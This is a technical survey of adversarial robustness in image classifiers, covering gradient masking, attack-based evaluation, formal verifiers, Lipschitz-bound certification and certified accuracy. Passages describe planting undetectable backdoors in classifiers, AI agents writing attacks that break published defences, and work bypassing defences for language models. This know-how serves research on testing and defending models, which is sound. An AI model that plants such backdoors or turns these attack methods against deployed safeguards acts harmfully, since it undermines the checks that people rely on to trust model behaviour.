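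Randomised defences add noise to the image or switch off network units at random, so the gradient calculated in one run may not suit the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs. The network's answer can also vary between runs, so the tester must decide what counts as a change of answer. If an altered image receives the wrong class in 40% of runs, a single check will record a failed attack 60% of the time.

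Other defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The substitute gradients described earlier often let an attack succeed despite this, but the attacker has to notice the step and choose a substitute that points in a helpful direction.

### Masked gradients

Training can produce gradient masking, in which adversarial points exist but the gradients do not lead to them, even without a component such as Goodfellow's staircase. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several networks. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell again, so an attack that took one large step in that direction landed beyond the peak.

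Gomes also measured the accuracy of these networks on CIFAR-10 under increasingly strong attacks. The table gives percentages for changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. The last two rows are published defences.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD attacks of size 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM attacks of size 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
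| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

The network trained on FGSM was more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. For Adversarial Interpolation, the PGD result was misleading, since AutoAttack lowered the accuracy by a further 34.5 points. The network trained on PGD was only two points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

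Researchers look for several signs of masking. One is that an attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that also uses its gradients. Another is that allowing larger changes lowers the accuracy little or not at all. A third is that some accuracy remains under an attack with no size limit, which should bring it to zero because the attacker could replace the image with a different picture. Adversarial Interpolation showed the last two signs. Doubling the permitted change lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and its accuracy was still 4% with no limit.

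These checks can miss a masked network, as they did with the one trained with gradient clipping. PGD lowered its accuracy to 11.5%, compared with 41% for an output-only attack, and PGD without a size limit lowered it to zero. AutoAttack also lowered it to zero, so the 11.5% under PGD had overstated the network's robustness. Gomes therefore adds his own sign of masking, a large gap between the results of single-step and stronger attacks. He treats AutoAttack's result as the closest available measure of true robustness, but it is still an upper bound. The 39% for the two published defences could fall further under a better attack.

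### Random sampling, attack and verifier

Casadio and colleagues compared three ways of checking the robustness properties defined earlier:

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint accuracy | Uniform random draws from each ball | Average share of draws that satisfy the property |
| Constraint security | PGD | Share of images for which the attack finds no violation |
| Constraint satisfaction | Marabou, a verifier | Share of images for which the property holds on the whole ball |

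The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and a set of German traffic signs cropped to 48 by 48 pixels. Each dataset had ten classes. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and ε was 0.1 in the maximum norm. With ordinary training, they classified 88.2% of the clothing and 92.4% of the signs correctly. Other networks were trained with an added penalty for violating one of the properties.

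Random samples satisfied standard robustness 100% of the time, and the true class stayed above a threshold of 0.52 more than 98% of the time. Casadio and colleagues considered these results deceptive and did not analyse them further.

Their PGD results also show the weakness of random sampling. Small networks trained with added randomly perturbed images resisted PGD less well than those trained normally. On an 18-layer network, adding these images helped, but less than training against attacks or with the penalties.

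On the networks with ordinary training, Marabou found that the predicted class was constant on the whole ball for only three of the 200 clothing images (1.5%) and one of the 200 sign images (0.5%). The highest share was 34.0%, for the clothing network trained with a Lipschitz penalty.

It is tempting to conclude that random sampling overlooked adversarial points around 98.5% of the clothing images, but the figures do not support this, for several reasons:

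- They concern different properties. The sampling results are for standard robustness, with the very loose δ of 10 noted earlier, and for the threshold property. The 1.5% is for a constant class.
- They come from different networks. To make verification feasible, Casadio and colleagues reduced the hidden layer from 100 units to 30.
- One is an average over points and the other a count of images. If 2% of every ball violated a property, random draws would satisfy it 98% of the time, and the verifier would correctly confirm it for no image at all.
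- The 98.5% may include images on which Marabou ran out of time. Casadio and colleagues do not say how they counted these.

Timeouts may have affected the results. No network satisfied the Lipschitz property for any image, and the paper's conclusion calls that property "not yet feasible" for verifiers such as Marabou, so some of those zeros may reflect the verifier's limits. Another entry in the same table, 65.8%, does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 200 but does match 131 out of 199, possibly because one undecided image was left out.

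Even with a current verifier, timeouts can account for much of the gap between a network's accuracy and its certified accuracy. In the 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that classified 85.37% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the test images and reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33%. Up to 14.33 of the 25.09 points between the two accuracies may therefore be undecided cases, with no adversarial point found. The earlier comparison by Tjeng and colleagues is better evidence of what attacks miss, because their exact method determined whether each image had an adversarial point.

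### Published defences and the attacks that broke them

A defence is a method meant to make a network more robust, and an adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers commonly propose a defence and show that it resists known attacks, but stronger or merely better-tuned attacks then weaken it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

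In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried such attacks. Someone who builds a defence to stop one kind of attack may well test it with that kind and overlook another.

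Attackers tend to choose defences that look weak, so the count of thirty is not a failure rate. Croce and Hein came closer to a survey by running AutoAttack, without adapting it, on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Many of these models kept some robustness against AutoAttack, so a lower figure does not always mean the defence was worthless.

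AI systems can now do some of this work. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a course on the subject. They gave each to an AI agent, which had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within a set limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. In the first version of the study, the best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51, and the best on the course exercises broke 18 of the 24. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model on the research code, broke 30% of those implementations.

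The defences that survived were not necessarily more robust, though a table of attack results would list them all as unbroken. In the first version, the best agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in a usable form, and obtained gradients from only 22 of those. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow. In one case, the agent replaced the missing gradient with a made-up one based on the sum of the pixels, which was useless for the search. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

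### Networks with hidden adversarial points

In most experiments, nobody knows whether a failed attack missed an adversarial point. Zhou and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs, to have adversarial points at places they had chosen. Each network had ten of these points, 260 in all.

One part of the training loss pushed the network to give a wrong answer at each planted point, but only by a narrow margin, because a wide margin made the point easier to find. The other part trained the network to answer correctly at the points PGD reached. Correcting the network at new points could undo earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the results of up to 300 recent rounds of attack at once. When they used only the latest round, as in ordinary adversarial training, no planted point stayed hidden.

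They then searched the balls with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. Every attack failed for 206 of the 260 planted points, or 79%. On one network with 25 inputs and an ε of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 in the maximum norm. A cube extending that far in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ball, although the misclassified region may extend farther in some directions.

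The 79% result shows that a network can pass a much heavier attack than most papers report and still have an adversarial point in the ball. It does not estimate how often attacks miss such points in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to evade PGD. Adversarial training also teaches a network to resist PGD, so evaluating such a network with PGD alone may miss adversarial points too, though to a lesser extent.

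α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou each declared some of these balls robust, although the balls contained planted adversarial points. On one network, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made this error for every planted point that the attacks had missed. Zhou and colleagues had kept only such points, so the attacks could not have exposed these errors.

A tool can miss counterexamples that other tools find. The 2026 verification competition included a new set of 60 problems of this type, and Ladner and colleagues list how many counterexamples each tool found. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the problems, found 45, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. CORA's failure to find any was not evidence that the networks were robust. CORA did not report that they were, and its 14 proofs of robustness agreed with those of four other tools.

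### Fragility that no efficient test detects

Better attacks found many of those points, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that more effort will not always succeed, assuming secure digital signatures exist. In a secure signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, anyone can check the signatures, and nobody without the key can forge one in a feasible amount of time.

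Under this assumption, a dishonest developer can modify any classifier so that, using the secret key, the developer can slightly alter any input to get whatever answer they choose. Without the key, no efficient procedure that only queries the original and modified classifiers can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key.

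If the first classifier is robust, the second therefore passes practically every efficient query-based test that the first passes, even though it has an adversarial point near every input. The earlier spike argument showed that finitely many queries cannot rule out every possible function. This theorem goes further by showing that a developer can build a classifier that defeats every efficient tester who lacks the key.

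The theorem does not cover PGD, which uses the network's weights to calculate gradients. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for testers who can see the weights and the training data, but it applies to the random Fourier features training method and needs a different cryptographic assumption. Both results concern fragility that somebody planted on purpose, and do not show that ordinary training produces it. Neither result undermines a sound certifier, which would never certify a ball that contains an adversarial point.

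### Whether strong attacks are good enough in practice

One can still argue that strong adaptive attacks are enough for practical purposes. A real attacker also has to find the adversarial point, and probably has no better method than the researchers who failed. On the small network in the first comparison above, the attack distance was within 4% of the true distance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break image defences far more reliably than people do, so a thorough automatic search covers much of what an attacker would try. For many networks, no useful certificate is available, so an attack result is the only evidence.

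The strength of this argument depends on whether there is an adversary. If the only concern is random noise, random sampling measures the right thing. Casadio and colleagues interpret their first measure this way, as an estimate of how often an average user would encounter a violation. The estimate is useful only if the test noise resembles the noise in actual use.

Repeated failure is good evidence of robustness against an attacker with a known method and a limited budget. Suppose 1,000 independent restarts of an attack on one image all fail. Then, with 95% confidence, the next restart has at most a 0.3% chance of success. If the true chance is close to that limit, an attacker who runs only ten restarts will succeed at most about 3% of the time, but one who runs 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. The 1,000 failures are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of robustness against the second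 attacker.

A failed attack is weakest as evidence of robustness when an attacker can study the defence before choosing a method, because the failure of existing attacks shows little about a new one designed for that network. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had all survived attempts at adaptive attacks in their original evaluations. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. New methods may also arrive faster now, since AI agents in *Claudini* devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones against language models.

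Independent attempts to break a defence are stronger evidence than an author's own tests, especially if they use several losses, many restarts and at least one gradient-free method. A failed attack is easier to interpret if the same code succeeds on a similar undefended network, because this rules out some programming errors. Papers should report the attack, its settings and the number of restarts, and give the surviving accuracy as an upper bound on robust accuracy. Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under 25-step PGD, but AutoAttack later lowered this to 39%, so the 73.5% figure was correct only as an upper bound.

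## From a proved Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Proving robustness on a whole ball can take little computation. The earlier examples divided the margin at the centre by a proved Lipschitz bound, and a short theorem justifies that calculation.

### The margin theorem

Suppose a classifier answers y at x₀. For each other class j, let mⱼ(x) be the margin, meaning the score of y minus the score of j. Suppose also that L is a proved Lipschitz bound for every margin on the ε-ball around x₀, and that every margin at x₀ is greater than Lε. Then the classifier answers y throughout the ball:

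1. Take any x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and any class j other than y.
2. By the Lipschitz bound, |mⱼ(x) − mⱼ(x₀)| ≤ L‖x − x₀‖.
3. Since ‖x − x₀‖ is at most ε, the margin can fall by at most Lε, so mⱼ(x) ≥ mⱼ(x₀) − Lε.
4. By assumption mⱼ(x₀) > Lε, so mⱼ(x) > 0.
5. This holds for every j, so y has the largest score at x.

If the margins have different bounds, we divide each margin by its own bound and take the smallest result as the certified radius. In the photograph example, "cat" leads "fox" by 1.5 and "dog" by 3.8. With proved bounds of 3 and 10, the quotients are 0.5 and 0.38, so "dog" limits the radius to 0.38 even though "fox" has a higher score.

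The inequality in step 4 has to be strict. If a margin equals Lε, it can reach zero at the edge of the ball, and the answer there depends on how the program breaks ties. Brau and colleagues overlook this case when they state the theorem for distances up to and including the quotient.

An underestimate of L breaks the proof at step 2. Step 2 needs the inequality to hold for every x in the ball, but a tester who uses the largest sampled ratio L̂ instead of a proved bound has checked it only for the sampled pairs. At some other x the margin may fall by more than L̂‖x − x₀‖. If it does, the inequality is false, and the later steps depend on it even though their algebra is valid.

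Many methods bound the score function as a whole instead of each margin. When the vector of scores moves by v, the margin over j moves by v_y − vⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of v. The worst case is that y loses exactly as much as j gains and no other score moves. If L bounds the whole score function in the Euclidean norm, each margin therefore has the bound √2·L, and the certified radius is

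(smallest margin at x₀) / (√2·L).

With a margin of 1.5 and L = 3, this gives a radius of 0.35. Omitting the √2 gives 0.5, which is 41% too large. For a general p-norm, Brau and colleagues give this factor as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because the score for y can fall by the full amount while the score for j rises by the same amount.

Bounding the margins directly never gives a worse result than using the score function's Lipschitz constant, and it can give a much better one. Adding the same steep function to every score leaves the margins unchanged but can greatly increase that constant.

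### Multiplying the layers

A Lipschitz bound L for a layered network can be computed from its weights alone. One example is a network that alternates between affine layers, which compute Wx + b, and ReLU units.

When an affine layer receives two inputs x and y, the constant b cancels from the difference of the outputs, which is W(x − y). Its length is at most ‖W‖·‖x − y‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A layer of ReLU units never moves two vectors further apart, because |ReLU(s) − ReLU(t)| ≤ |s − t| in each coordinate. So the first affine layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most ‖W₁‖, the second by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on. For K affine layers, this gives

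L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded networks this way in the paper that named adversarial examples, and found the bounds very large. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends the rule to any function a program builds from simple differentiable steps. Sigmoid units and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, contribute a factor of at most 1. Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has no Lipschitz constant on the whole input space, because it multiplies functions of the input together and its slope grows without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

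The product is a valid bound only if each factor is at least the true spectral norm, but the usual way of computing that norm approaches it from below.

### A network to check by hand

Take a classifier with one input that answers A where

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5

is positive, and B where it is negative. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the classifier answers B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A outside that interval.

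The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, so its spectral norm is √2. The second layer adds the two numbers, which takes the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to 2, so its spectral norm is also √2. The product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, but the true constant is 1, because the network computes |x|, which never changes faster than x.

The product is too large because the two layers never reach their maximum stretch together. The second layer stretches most when its two inputs move by the same amount in the same direction, but at most one of them moves at a time because one ReLU unit is always off.

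At x = 2 the margin is 1.5. The nearest point where the answer changes is x = 0.5, so the true distance is also 1.5. The table compares this distance with the radius that each candidate for L gives. The sampled ratio is 1/3, because f is 0.5 at x = −1 and 1.5 at x = 2, a change of 1 over a distance of 3.

| Number used as L | Value | Radius at x = 2 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the sampled pair (−1, 2) | 1/3 | 4.5 | No |
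| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1.5 | Yes, up to a tie at the edge |
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |

The false radius of 4.5 gives a ball from −2.5 to 6.5, which contains the whole interval where the classifier answers B. The tester sees no sign of this because the classifier answers A at both sampled points. The product bound certifies a radius of only half the true distance, but that certificate is correct.

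This example also shows the loss from the √2. If the classifier's two scores are |x| and 0.5, the score function has Lipschitz constant 1, and the whole-function formula gives a radius of 1.06. If the scores are f/2 and −f/2, the constant is 1/√2, and the formula gives 1.5, which is exact. Both versions assign the same class to every input.

For |x|, no choice of weights removes the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant, which is 1. Goujon notes that a ReLU network cannot compute |x| exactly if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. To bend the function, some inputs must pass through the flat part of a unit, and the later layers cannot restore the slope lost there. If the product of the norms were at most 1, rescaling the layers could bring every norm to at most 1 without changing the function. Every ReLU network that computes |x| exactly therefore has a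 product bound above 1. By Goujon's theorem, ReLU networks with a product of 1 can approximate |x| as closely as we like on a bounded interval, but they need many more layers.

In deeper networks the gap can multiply. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which each matrix stretches one random direction far more than any other. The ReLU units between two layers can only keep or delete coordinates, so they can only partly align one layer's strongest output direction with the next layer's strongest input direction. At best, each layer of units leaves a factor of 1/π. With five affine layers and four layers of units between them, the product of the layers' norms would be about 97 times too large. In practice the directions are not independent and are less dominant, and Scaman and Virmaux present the idealised result as the most improvement one can hope for.

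### Why nobody simply computes the constant

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length among these regions. So in principle a program could list the regions and take the maximum. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions, but with 784 inputs and 1,000 units the limit is above 10³⁰⁰.

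Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with two affine layers. If an algorithm could solve this problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

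The difficulty is easiest to see in a special case from Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*. They consider networks that only add up ReLU units,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

Each unit that is on adds its weight vector aᵣ to the gradient. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that a subset of the weight vectors can sum to. The worked network has this form, apart from the constant 0.5. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the subsets sum to 0, 1, −1 and 0, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. With n units there are 2ⁿ subsets, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether any subset's sum reaches a given Euclidean length is NP-complete. These networks are convex, which makes their minimum easy to find but does not help with finding their steepest slope.

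It is also hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant with limited error, though such an approximation would be useful. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows how to turn any graph into a network whose steepest slope equals the size of the graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Because this size is very hard to approximate, Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their theorem covers the maximum norm and the sum of absolute changes.

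However, Jordan and Dimakis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI released a machine-checked proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Jordan and Dimakis's theorem, as stated, therefore no longer supports their conclusion, and the hardness of approximation needs another basis.

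Froese and colleagues prove a hardness result for approximating the Lipschitz constant that relies only on P ≠ NP. They describe Jordan and Dimakis's result as NP-hardness and give a stronger one for networks with three affine layers. The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network g is positive anywhere. If g is never positive, passing its output through one more ReLU gives a network that is zero everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 0. Otherwise, for the networks in the proof, the new network's constant is positive. An algorithm that is always right to within a factor of ten, or even a million, must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also decide whether g is positive anywhere.

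If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time method for certifying an upper bound on L overestimates L by an arbitrarily large factor on some three-layer networks.

Both 2026 papers also address whether the problem is easy when there are few inputs. The time needed to list the regions has the number of inputs as an exponent on the size of the network. A better algorithm would keep that exponent fixed, but the papers rule this out under a further assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the assumption could still be true although the hypothesis is false. The papers' more precise limits on running time assume the hypothesis itself, which was refuted shortly after both appeared, so those limits are no longer supported.

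| Claim | Networks | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact algorithm | 2 layers, even convex | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any factor | 3 layers | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No exact algorithm with an exponent independent of the number of inputs | 2 layers, even convex | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Listing the regions is close to the fastest exact method | 2 or more layers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unsupported |

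These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier. Jordan and Dimakis describe an exact method, LipMIP, which writes the gradient calculation as a mixed-integer program. It can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. The difficulty also depends on the norm. For convex networks of any depth, Froese and colleagues compute the exact constant in polynomial time when the distance between inputs is the sum of absolute changes, but the Euclidean version is NP-complete.

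### Tighter upper bounds

The product bound is computed from each layer separately, and better bounds account for how the layers interact. For each pair of neighbouring affine layers, Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip searches for the on/off pattern of the units between them that gives the largest stretch. For the worked network, the slope under a pattern is s₁ − s₂, where each s is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. The largest absolute value of this slope is 1, so SeqLip gives the exact constant.

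For layers of more than about 20 units, trying every pattern takes too long, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the best one by gradient ascent. In the cases where they could check the search, its error was at most 1%. But the search, like an attack, can stop short of the maximum and may then return a number too low to be an upper bound, so SeqLip computed this way is useful as a diagnostic but not as a certificate.

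Semidefinite programming avoids that problem. The slope between any two points of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, which gives quadratic inequalities that link the units' inputs and outputs. A solver then looks for the smallest L that it can prove from these inequalities. LipSDP, whose bounds appeared earlier beside the sampled gradients, uses this method. It needs far more computation than multiplying norms, and researchers have mostly applied it to small networks after training.

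Another improvement is to bound the slope only within the ball. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), Huang, Zhang and colleagues first calculate the range of values that each unit can receive when the input stays in the ball. A ReLU whose input is never positive there always outputs 0, so they delete its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices. The product of the reduced matrices' spectral norms is a valid bound on the ball, and it is at most the original product because deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm.

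In the worked network, the ball of radius 1.4 around x = 2 runs from 0.6 to 3.4, where ReLU(−x) is always 0. Without that unit, both remaining matrices are the number 1, so their product is 1. The margin of 1.5 exceeds 1 × 1.4, so the ball is certified, although the global product bound gave a radius of only 0.75. The same reasoning works for every radius below 1.5. The user has to choose ε before calculating L, because more units may be active in a larger ball.

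Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound the margin itself, without a Lipschitz constant. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry these linear bounds through the network to the margin. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, explain that the approximation error comes from unstable units, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the ball. If a unit's input t ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75(t + 1). At t = 0 this line allows an output of 0.75, while the true output is 0. The verifier can remove this error by splitting the ball into a part where t is negative and a part where it is not, because the unit is linear on each part. But splitting on k unstable units can produce 2ᵏ cases, so the verifier runs out of time on large networks. Propagation and splitting together can also bound local Lipschitz constants,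 and Han and Kim describe the resulting bounds as nearly as tight as those from mixed-integer programs.

### Are proved bounds too loose to be useful?

For an ordinary trained network, the product of spectral norms is often so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Critics can fairly say that a guarantee against changes far too small to see has little value, and that a sampled estimate at least gives a number of plausible size.

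Better bounds solve only part of the problem, because the networks themselves are often fragile. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, so even an exact calculation could not certify a larger radius. For a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1, the certified radius is about 0.24, even though its margin at the image is only about 0.34 by the √2 formula.

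Researchers therefore train networks so that the bound is small from the start. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. There are several ways to enforce this on a weight matrix W:

- Add a penalty during training that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. At zero penalty the matrix preserves all lengths. Training only brings the penalty close to zero, so this method alone does not guarantee the bound.
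- Calculate W from other numbers by a formula that always gives an acceptable matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ preserves lengths for every square matrix θ. For a 2 × 2 matrix it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
- Change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one length-preserving matrix to another.

The choice of activation also matters, because ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. Many of these networks use MaxMin, which takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. It only reorders its inputs, so it preserves the length of the input vector. With MaxMin or an absolute-value unit, a network can compute |x| − 0.5 with a product bound of exactly 1, so the certified radius at x = 2 is 1.5, the true distance to the decision boundary.

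Training must enlarge the margins as well as keep the Lipschitz constant small, because a network that gives every class nearly the same score also has a small constant. In the Euclidean norm, a network's certified accuracy at ε is the share of test points where the correct class leads every other by more than √2·Lε. One common loss is the amount by which the lead falls short of this threshold. Leino and colleagues' abstaining network implements the same condition with an extra class, whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·Lε. The network abstains if the extra class has the highest score, and otherwise its answer is certified.

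Huang and colleagues trained with their local bound and capped each ReLU's output so that more units would be constant within the ball. This let them delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. At a Euclidean ε of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, they certified 54.3% of the test images with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin, a record at the time.

Han and Kim start with a network trained against attacks and replace some of its unstable ReLUs with straight lines, which a verifier doesn't need to approximate. After training the network further against attacks, they could certify more inputs. They also state that replacing a ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 cannot raise the local Lipschitz constant, but it can raise the exact constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but replacing the second ReLU with x gives ReLU(x) − x, whose constant is 1. The replacement may still tighten the bound that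 a verifier can prove, and certification relies on that bound.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification is most useful when training prepares the network for it. They note that the best verifiers of 2021 could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network. When a network has a known Lipschitz bound, the certificate comes with the prediction, because the margins can be computed directly from the network's scores.

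They also argue that robustness, accuracy and easy certification do not conflict in principle, provided inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. A simple construction shows this by scoring each class as minus the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class. Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit the input moves, so the margin between two classes changes by at most 2. At a member of one class, the margin over any other class is at least 2ε, so the theorem certifies every radius below ε, and every member is classified correctly. But the construction assumes we already know which inputs belong to each class, which a network has to learn from examples. The trade-offs researchers observe may therefore come from limited data and imperfect training.

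### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

In practice, certified accuracy is still lower than accuracy under attack. A fair comparison needs the same data, norm and ε, and published records rarely share all three. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 but state neither the ε nor the norm, so that figure can't be meaningfully compared with a certified accuracy at a Euclidean ε of 36/255.

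A Euclidean certificate of radius 36/255 doesn't cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74. The certified radius would have to be about twelve times as large to cover them all.

The teacher and student networks of Melis and colleagues allow a direct comparison at 2/255 in the maximum norm on CIFAR-10. The teacher's accuracy under attack is 72.41% and the student's certified accuracy is 65.08%, so the student's true robust accuracy is at most 7.3 percentage points below the teacher's and could equal it. These may not be the best results at that ε, and the gap may be wider at larger values.

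Lipschitz-bounded networks have recently become much larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a Euclidean ε of 1, they raised certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. On CIFAR-10, they report the best certified accuracy of any Lipschitz-bounded network.

LipNeXt uses the third training method above, which keeps the matrices length-preserving at every step. Nobody has found a way to do this directly for convolutions, the operations that combine neighbouring pixels in most image networks. Hu and colleagues instead rotate the channels at each position, shift some of them to neighbouring positions, and rotate them back. A shift only rearranges numbers, so every part of the operation preserves lengths. Hu and colleagues train in low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so whether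 the bound holds also depends on rounding.

Extra data helps both kinds of training, but neither can rely on it alone. The 74% record used 300 million artificially generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who set the record estimate that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. For Lipschitz-bounded networks, Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ten doublings would require about a thousand times as much data.

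A better attack can lower an accuracy measured by attack, while a better certifier can only raise a correctly certified accuracy. Suppose inputs come from some distribution and an attacker changes each by at most ε, in any way and with any knowledge of the network. Mangal and colleagues prove that if these changes never alter the true class, the expected accuracy is at least the certified accuracy on that distribution. A test set gives only an estimate of that certified accuracy.

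### Whether norm balls are the right target

A larger certified radius is of little use if attackers do not make small changes to every pixel. Mangal and colleagues describe the criticism that the norm ball is both too weak and too strong a model of an attacker. It is too weak because real attackers can make large changes. For example, people have fooled face recognition with patterned glasses and used stickers to make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model is also too strong because it lets the attacker set every input value exactly, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do.

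A sticker on a photograph illustrates the first complaint. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the sticker covers 1% of the image and changes each value it covers by half the brightness range, the change has a Euclidean length of about 19, so a certificate at ε = 1 does not cover it. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

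Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in a norm ball is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a network that fails after an invisible change is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. This argument is convincing when the attacker can edit the image file, but less so when the attacker can only alter the scene in front of the camera and may be unable to produce the particular change that fools the network.

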